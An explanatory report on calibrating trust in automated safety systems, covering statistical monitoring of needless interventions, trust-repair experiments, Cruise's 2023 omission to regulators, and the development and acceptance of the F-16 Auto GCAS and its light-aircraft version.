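| 5 or more | 5.3% | 42% | 71% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 15% | 55% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 4% | 39% |

A threshold of seven suits an operator who plans ten checks, but it will miss a real change more often. Checking after every intervention and stopping whenever the count looks bad causes even more false alarms, because each check is another opportunity for a bad count to occur by chance.

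A running score lets the operator check the record as often as they like without raising the risk of a false alarm. The operator adds 1.1 for each needless intervention, subtracts 2 for every 100 hours, and reopens the claim if the score reaches 3. The score compares the accepted rate with one three times as high. If the accepted rate is right, the score has at most about a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 3. Six needless interventions after 200 hours give a score of 2.6, and seven give 3.7. A long good spell pushes the score far below zero, which hides a later decline, so the operator should restart it after every update, although each restart brings a new risk of a false alarm.

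If a failure could kill someone, the operator should act on the first case instead of counting how many occur. One example is the guardrail pushing an aircraft's nose down near the ground.

### Repairing trust and repairing the system

Researchers have tested whether a machine can help regain people's trust after a failure by apologising, explaining, promising to do better or denying fault. In a 2023 experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, 240 people worked with a simulated robot that made three mistakes and responded to each in one of these ways. None of the responses fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well over repeated failures, and denials worked worst.

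The timing of an apology or promise after a failure may matter more than its wording. Robinette, Howard and Wagner had a robot guide 319 people through a virtual office, make a mistake, and later ask them to follow it in an emergency. An apology or promise right after the mistake had no useful effect, but the same words regained people's trust when the robot used them while asking to be followed.

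That result should worry anyone responsible for a crew, because the apology persuaded people to rely on a robot guide that had just failed them and had given no evidence that it had improved. Experiments of this kind generally count a rise in trust as a success, but if the system is no better than before, the rise may be misuse. Fike and colleagues also point out that people may blame a failure on temporary outside causes, which makes them slower to stop relying on an unreliable system.

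Restoring a system's trustworthiness after a failure means finding the cause, fixing it and showing that the fix works. An explanation can help if it identifies the conditions in which the failure occurs, because the crew can then avoid them. A denial that the system was at fault can also be correct, if the logs show another cause. How far the crew can rely on a promise from the maker depends on how well the maker has kept earlier ones.

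Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that monitored its users' trust. When it rated a user's trust as too high, its rules called for an explanation, a remedy borrowed from research on repairing trust. In all six cases where somebody corrected the chatbot's output instead, the gap between its two scores narrowed. Six cases and crude scores are weak evidence, but improving the output is a sensible response to a user who expects too much.

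### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

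Cruise staff met California's motor vehicle department the next day and played a video of the crash. They knew about the dragging but did not mention it. The department later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had relied on the full video to show the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had probably obscured the end. Cruise had also told journalists that the car braked, without saying what it did next.

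The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November. In December it dismissed nine other senior managers and laid off about a quarter of its staff. It later paid $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

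The omission was only part of the cause. The department gave two reasons for the suspension: the cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The dragging was a serious failure in itself, but Cruise could correct the software with an update, and it recalled 950 cars to do so. The omission was harder to repair because it cast doubt on everything else the company had reported, including the crash record that supported its claim to be safe. If staff had described the dragging at that first meeting, the department might still have restricted the cars, but it would have had less reason to doubt the company.

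### Restricting, withdrawing and reinstating a system

An operator should agree on the response to a failure before one happens, and give the decision to someone who does not lose money or standing when the system is off.

| What has happened | Response | What would justify lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless failures exceed the agreed limit | Reopen the claim and review more of the system's work | A cause that engineers have found and fixed, or a new period within the limit |
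| Failures occur only in conditions the crew can recognise | Bar the system from those conditions | A fix that works on the recorded cases and in new trials under the same conditions |
| A dangerous failure has no known cause, or got past the guardrail | Withdraw the function from every copy | Engineers can reproduce the failure, and outside reviewers accept the repair |
| The log has gaps, or the maker has withheld something | Withdraw any authority that depended on that evidence | Independent access to the original records |

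Before withdrawing a system, the operator should compare it with what the crew will use instead. Giving up a better system after one ordinary error is algorithm aversion, and on a spacecraft there may be no alternative. The crew also has to be able to do the job without the system. In four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found at least one growth in 28 per cent of colonoscopy patients before the clinics introduced AI to help find growths, and in 22 per cent afterwards. Other changes could explain part of the fall, but a crew that may have to take over should keep practising.

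A system returning to service after a failure should restart at an earlier stage than the one it left. Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, nine months after the Tempe crash, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. It limited the cars to 25 miles an hour, down from 45, and put a second person back in each one. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber's software no longer waited a second before braking and could predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. After these changes, the 50,000 earlier trips around Tempe were little evidence about the new arrangement, so Uber had to start its record almost from nothing.

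## How fighter pilots came to accept an automatic recovery system

In 1984 the US Air Force began work on the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The system did not enter service until 2014, and many of the pilots it was meant to protect did not want it. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from an air safety society, reports "fierce resistance from the pilot community".

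Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and an aircraft that pulls up by itself at the wrong moment could ruin an attack. But pilots also fly working aircraft into the ground because they have lost track of which way is up, or because they have passed out in a hard turn that drained the blood from their brains. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a review that Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, began in 2003. He found that most of the pilots killed in fighter and attack aircraft had reacted too late or could not react at all. Neither combat nor mechanical failure caused most of the deaths.

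### Taking control and giving it back

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the system works. An inertial navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, and the computer projects its path over that map. The computer also models the escape it would fly if it had to act now, a fast roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The system does nothing while that escape would clear the ground with time to spare. When the spare time runs out, it flies the escape and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

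Pilots can end a recovery at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tests aircraft. They can also switch the system off, so it can only save pilots who are willing to leave it on.

Auto GCAS is conventional software. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose a way to certify a version for light aircraft. They call the system deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same response, and note that engineers can test its rules one by one and then together. Nobody can test a neural network this way. A pilot cannot follow the computer's calculations in the last seconds of a dive, but somebody can explain them on the ground beforehand. The F-16's history is therefore a good guide to how people come to accept a machine that takes the controls, but a weaker guide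 to how they might come to trust one that uses a neural network.

### Why warnings were not enough

Before Auto GCAS, designers had tried to prevent these crashes with warnings. Niedober and colleagues list three problems with the warnings. They sounded so often when nothing was wrong that pilots turned them off. They could not help a pilot who was unconscious or disoriented. Even an alert pilot might misunderstand a warning or fly the escape maneuver badly. A Pentagon safety council that studied the question in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous warning systems.

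The developers of Auto GCAS gave it three principles, in order of priority: it must do no harm, it must not impede the pilot, and it must avoid collisions. According to Airman Magazine, the Air Force meant the first principle to ensure that the system would not make the aircraft go out of control or push the aircraft or pilot past what they can withstand. The second was meant to keep the system in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets or keeps close formation.

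Preventing collisions ranks last, although it is the system's purpose, because pilots would switch off a system that pulled up whenever the ground was near, as they had switched off the warnings. Such a system would prevent more collisions only until then. The first principle addresses a worse problem, a safeguard that creates an emergency, as the A321's stall protection did.

### The last second and a half

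To avoid impeding pilots, the developers had to know how long a pilot would wait before pulling up. They measured this in flight trials in 1997, with help from Sweden. Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had felt, so that the researchers could tell if someone had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

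Earlier researchers had looked for a minimum height above the ground. The trials measured time instead, counting back from the last moment when a hard recovery would still miss the ground. Time is the better measure because a safe height depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. In a second and a half at 500 knots, an F-16 loses about 110 feet in a 5-degree dive and about 900 feet in a 45-degree dive.

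Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it was aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still avoid the ground. A system that acted earlier would interrupt pilots who still had control of the situation. The 1.5 seconds also had to cover every error in the map, the sensors and the computer's model of the recovery. If those errors could add up to two seconds, the system would have to start too early for the pilots or risk starting too late to avoid the ground.

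This limit explains why better warnings could not have solved the problem. Earlier research had shown that a fully aware pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. A warning therefore has to sound at least two seconds before the last moment for a recovery, which is half a second earlier than pilots will tolerate. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning can give pilots enough time without being a nuisance. An automatic recovery does not wait for the pilot to react, so it can start late enough to be acceptable.

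The pilots accepted the automatic takeover more readily than the advice, which seems counterintuitive because designers usually expect the opposite. The advice had to come before the pilots needed it, whereas the system took over when they would already have acted if they could.

### From 1984 to the squadrons

Pilots' resistance was only one reason for the delay. The first version used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below, and covered only part of the aircraft's range of speeds and manoeuvres. The digital terrain map was added between 1990 and 1992. By 1996 the Air Force had run out of money for the project, so the team looked abroad for support and found it in Sweden. The team did not have a version that covered the aircraft's full range until 1998.

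The Air Force was also reluctant to adopt the system. In interviews for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues heard that combat equipment often got money before safety equipment. Some decision-makers still believed that good pilots don't crash and that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak", so they had no reason to ask how well the system worked.

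Mapes's review was well timed, because in May 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered all the armed services to halve their accidents. An earlier study had only counted crashes, so Mapes collected flying hours and calculated crash rates. The safety council later concluded that fighters could meet the target only with Auto GCAS, and it provided $2.5 million to restart development. Supporters began to present the system as a way to preserve combat strength as well as lives.

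### What 1,670 recoveries prove

The final development tests ended in the autumn of 2010. According to Airman Magazine, they took 103 flights and included 1,670 automatic recoveries "without a single failure". Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports more than 2,000 for the same project. It covers tests of both Auto GCAS and a button that lets a disoriented pilot call for a recovery, so its count may include recoveries that pilots started themselves.

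By the rule of three, 1,670 recoveries without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the system fails in fewer than about 0.18 per cent of activations. Two thousand would lower this limit to 0.15 per cent. Either limit is excellent for a system that acts only when the pilot would otherwise probably die.

The calculation holds for service only if the tests resembled service. Test pilots knew that a recovery was coming, and they chose where and how to dive. Because the software is deterministic, repeating a dive mostly retests the sensors and the aircraft rather than the program's logic, so the variety of the dives matters more than their number. Edwards also reports that engineers later adjusted the path predictions, the recoveries, the height margins and the displays. The engineers called these changes minor, but the changes affected the functions that the 1,670 recoveries had tested,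 so an assessor should discount the record slightly.

The recoveries also don't show how often the system intervenes needlessly, because needless interventions happen during ordinary flying. Even if all 103 flights had been free of them, the same rule would show only that they occur on fewer than about 3 per cent of flights. An F-16 squadron would not tolerate one needless recovery in every 33 flights, so the evidence that they were rare enough had to come mainly from the 1.5-second limit and from use in service.

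The Air Force's estimate that the system would have prevented up to 98 per cent of past crashes is consistent with a perfect test record, because the estimate includes crashes outside the conditions in which the system can work. LeClair and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes inactive when the landing gear is extended. The Air Force's system also depends on the navigation data and the terrain map, and it cannot prevent collisions with other aircraft. The Air Force has been developing a separate system for those.

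### What the testers thought

Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had all flown with Auto GCAS. Half of them had worked with it for at least two and a half years. The pilots filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews. The researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that these pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably, because its display showed when it was about to act, and because it flew the same wings-level pull-up they had learned in training. Since they would have chosen that manoeuvre themselves, they could judge it without following the computer's reasoning.

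Both the pilots and the engineers described their attitude as "healthy skepticism", which meant withholding trust until tests had justified it. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them. The engineers said their eventual trust in the system depended on the data, and that their first impression had little effect on it. If this is accurate, their trust was justified.

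The researchers asked both groups to mark their trust on a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and a diagonal line where trust matched capability. The eleven pilots who completed it tended to place their early trust well below the line and their current trust just below it. The engineers' marks showed a similar change. But the participants judged both the system's capability and their own trust, and they recalled their early views after years of work, so the graph shows only that they thought their trust had become well calibrated.

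The engineers and pilots also chose the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with in Auto GCAS, on a scale from 1, where a person does nearly everything, to 10, where the computer decides everything, including whether to tell anyone. Eighty per cent of the engineers and 65 per cent of the pilots chose level 7, where the computer does the whole job and then has to tell the person what it did. The pilots' choice was surprising because fighter pilots value being in control, but level 7 matches what Auto GCAS does, and these pilots had helped to develop it. They might have answered differently about a machine they had not tested.

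In interviews, pilots expressed several attitudes that could lead to disuse. Some thought the system would be good for their colleagues but that they were too competent to need it themselves. Others had heard that it did not work, a claim based on the crash of an aircraft that did not have it. Some had flown with a different system with a similar name and believed it was this one. The test pilots said they were more willing to trust new equipment when another pilot presented it than when a manager or engineer did.

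Pilots could also misuse the system. Three of the 15 said that having Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one had already become more comfortable flying low. Some worried that the display would encourage this. It shows two arrowheads that move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of recovery and meet when the system takes over. A pilot can use them to judge how much lower the aircraft can go. Pilots who tested the system during development mostly wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those who tested it for operational use mostly wanted them on.

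If the system prevents 98 per cent of crashes into the ground, 2 per cent still happen, so pilots would have to get into 50 times as many dangerous situations to bring the number of crashes back to where it was. This rough calculation assumes that the system works equally well for pilots who fly low on purpose. Lyons and colleagues point out, however, that the system's design assumes pilots will fly as they did before.

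### Pilots in service

Koltai and colleagues warn that test pilots who spend years on a system may become biased in its favor. Researchers therefore then studied the pilots who received Auto GCAS but had not helped build it.

In an online survey, 142 operational Air Force pilots answered questions about the automatic recovery system and themselves. Their trust was related to their characteristics, what they had learned about the system and their circumstances, much as laboratory research would predict. Only about 12 per cent, or roughly 17 pilots, had experienced an activation. The rest had to judge the system from training, other pilots' accounts and the fact that it had never activated for them. Because the pilots were surveyed only once, the results cannot show whether knowing more about the system led them to trust it or trusting it led them to learn more.

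Interviews can show more about how opinions form. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of a study of serving F-16 pilots. It used semi-structured interviews, in which researchers prepare the topics but let the conversation develop. The pilots generally trusted the system, and reports of lives saved had strengthened their trust, though they also described a healthy scepticism. An activation did not seem to harm a pilot's reputation, which matters because a pilot who expected to be mocked for needing a rescue might switch the system off. Some thought the arrowheads could change how people flew, as the test pilots had feared.

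The pilots in service tended to blame the system's faults on hardware rather than on its design. They may have been right, and a failed sensor on one aircraft is weak evidence about the rest of the fleet. But the same belief would lead them to keep trusting the system despite evidence of a real design flaw, so someone has to check their explanation against the maintenance records.

Joseph Lyons, who worked on several of these studies, said in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots had not much liked the idea at first, but had learned to appreciate that it could save their lives, and "it does not interfere very often".

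### Counting the saves

Airman Magazine describes one rescue in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, kept calling on him to recover. With less than four seconds left, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. O'Sullivan did not know whether the student had woken up or the system had acted until they watched the recording from the cockpit display.

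Such stories are persuasive partly because pilots can imagine themselves in the same situation. They are also better evidence than most stories because the recordings show that the computer, rather than the pilot, was flying.

The official count of saves began with an F-16 over Syria, which Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions as the first. The count had reached four by mid-2016, and eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, have since credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Their totals can differ because they are published at different times and because some count pilots while others count aircraft, and some F-16s have two seats. The Air Force originally expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service.

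These rescues are strong evidence that Auto GCAS is worth having, but they cannot show how often it works. Calculating that would also require the number of times it should have acted and did not. Mapes found the same gap in the earlier crash study, which had no denominators. A useful public record would list every crash into the ground by an F-16 that carried the system, and report whether it was on, whether it acted and why it did not prevent the crash.

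### The version for light aircraft

Small private aircraft also fly into the ground, and NASA has adapted the technology for them. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested one version in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy Architecture*. They simulated more than 60,000 dangerous situations, and the system prevented a crash in 98.45 per cent of them. They also replayed the recorded tracks of more than 8,000 real flights by Cessna 172s, a common training aircraft, and found that the system would have intervened needlessly at least once on 34.05 per cent of them.

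Most of these interventions were near airports, where a normal landing can look like an imminent crash. Pilots practising landings set the system off at the same point on each circuit. A fighter's system can switch off when the pilot lowers the wheels, but the wheels on most Cessna 172s are always down. The researchers tried ignoring threats in rectangles around known runways. In one month of flights, this raised the share with no intervention from 40 to 66 per cent, which was still far too low.

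The replay may not have measured the rate exactly. The tracks gave position and speed about once a second but not the aircraft's bank angle, so the researchers had to estimate it, and they left out the wind. At least one false activation came from a wrong altitude in the track data. Still, such errors are unlikely to explain a problem that affected a third of flights and clustered around runways.

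LeClair and colleagues describe real flight trials of another version, which produced few needless activations in 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours. They also found serious deficiencies in the software. They propose a limit of one needless activation in 1,000 hours for aircraft cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains. Even if the trials had produced none, 61.3 hours would only support a claim that the rate was below about one in 20 hours. They think flight tests and simulator sessions are unlikely to establish rates as low as the proposed limit without very large numbers of computer simulations.

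For failures that could cause a crash, LeClair and colleagues propose comparing the number of collisions with the system to the number without it. Suppose 100 aircraft would have hit the ground. If the system saves 95 of them but causes one healthy aircraft to crash, there are six collisions instead of 100, a ratio of 0.06. Any ratio below 1 means the system saves more aircraft than it destroys. Because such a ratio still allows the system to crash some healthy aircraft, they set a separate, stricter limit on activations that create a danger where there was none.

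Designers of the light-aircraft version cannot assume that the F-16's limit of 1.5 seconds will suit private pilots either. Niedober and colleagues think it should hold for any aircraft because the calculation already allows for how hard each type can manoeuvre, but the limit came from military pilots who were used to flying low. A private pilot may pull up much sooner, in which case the system could act earlier without being a nuisance, and a warning might even give the pilot enough time to react. The developers could test this by repeating the 1997 trials with private pilots in light aircraft.
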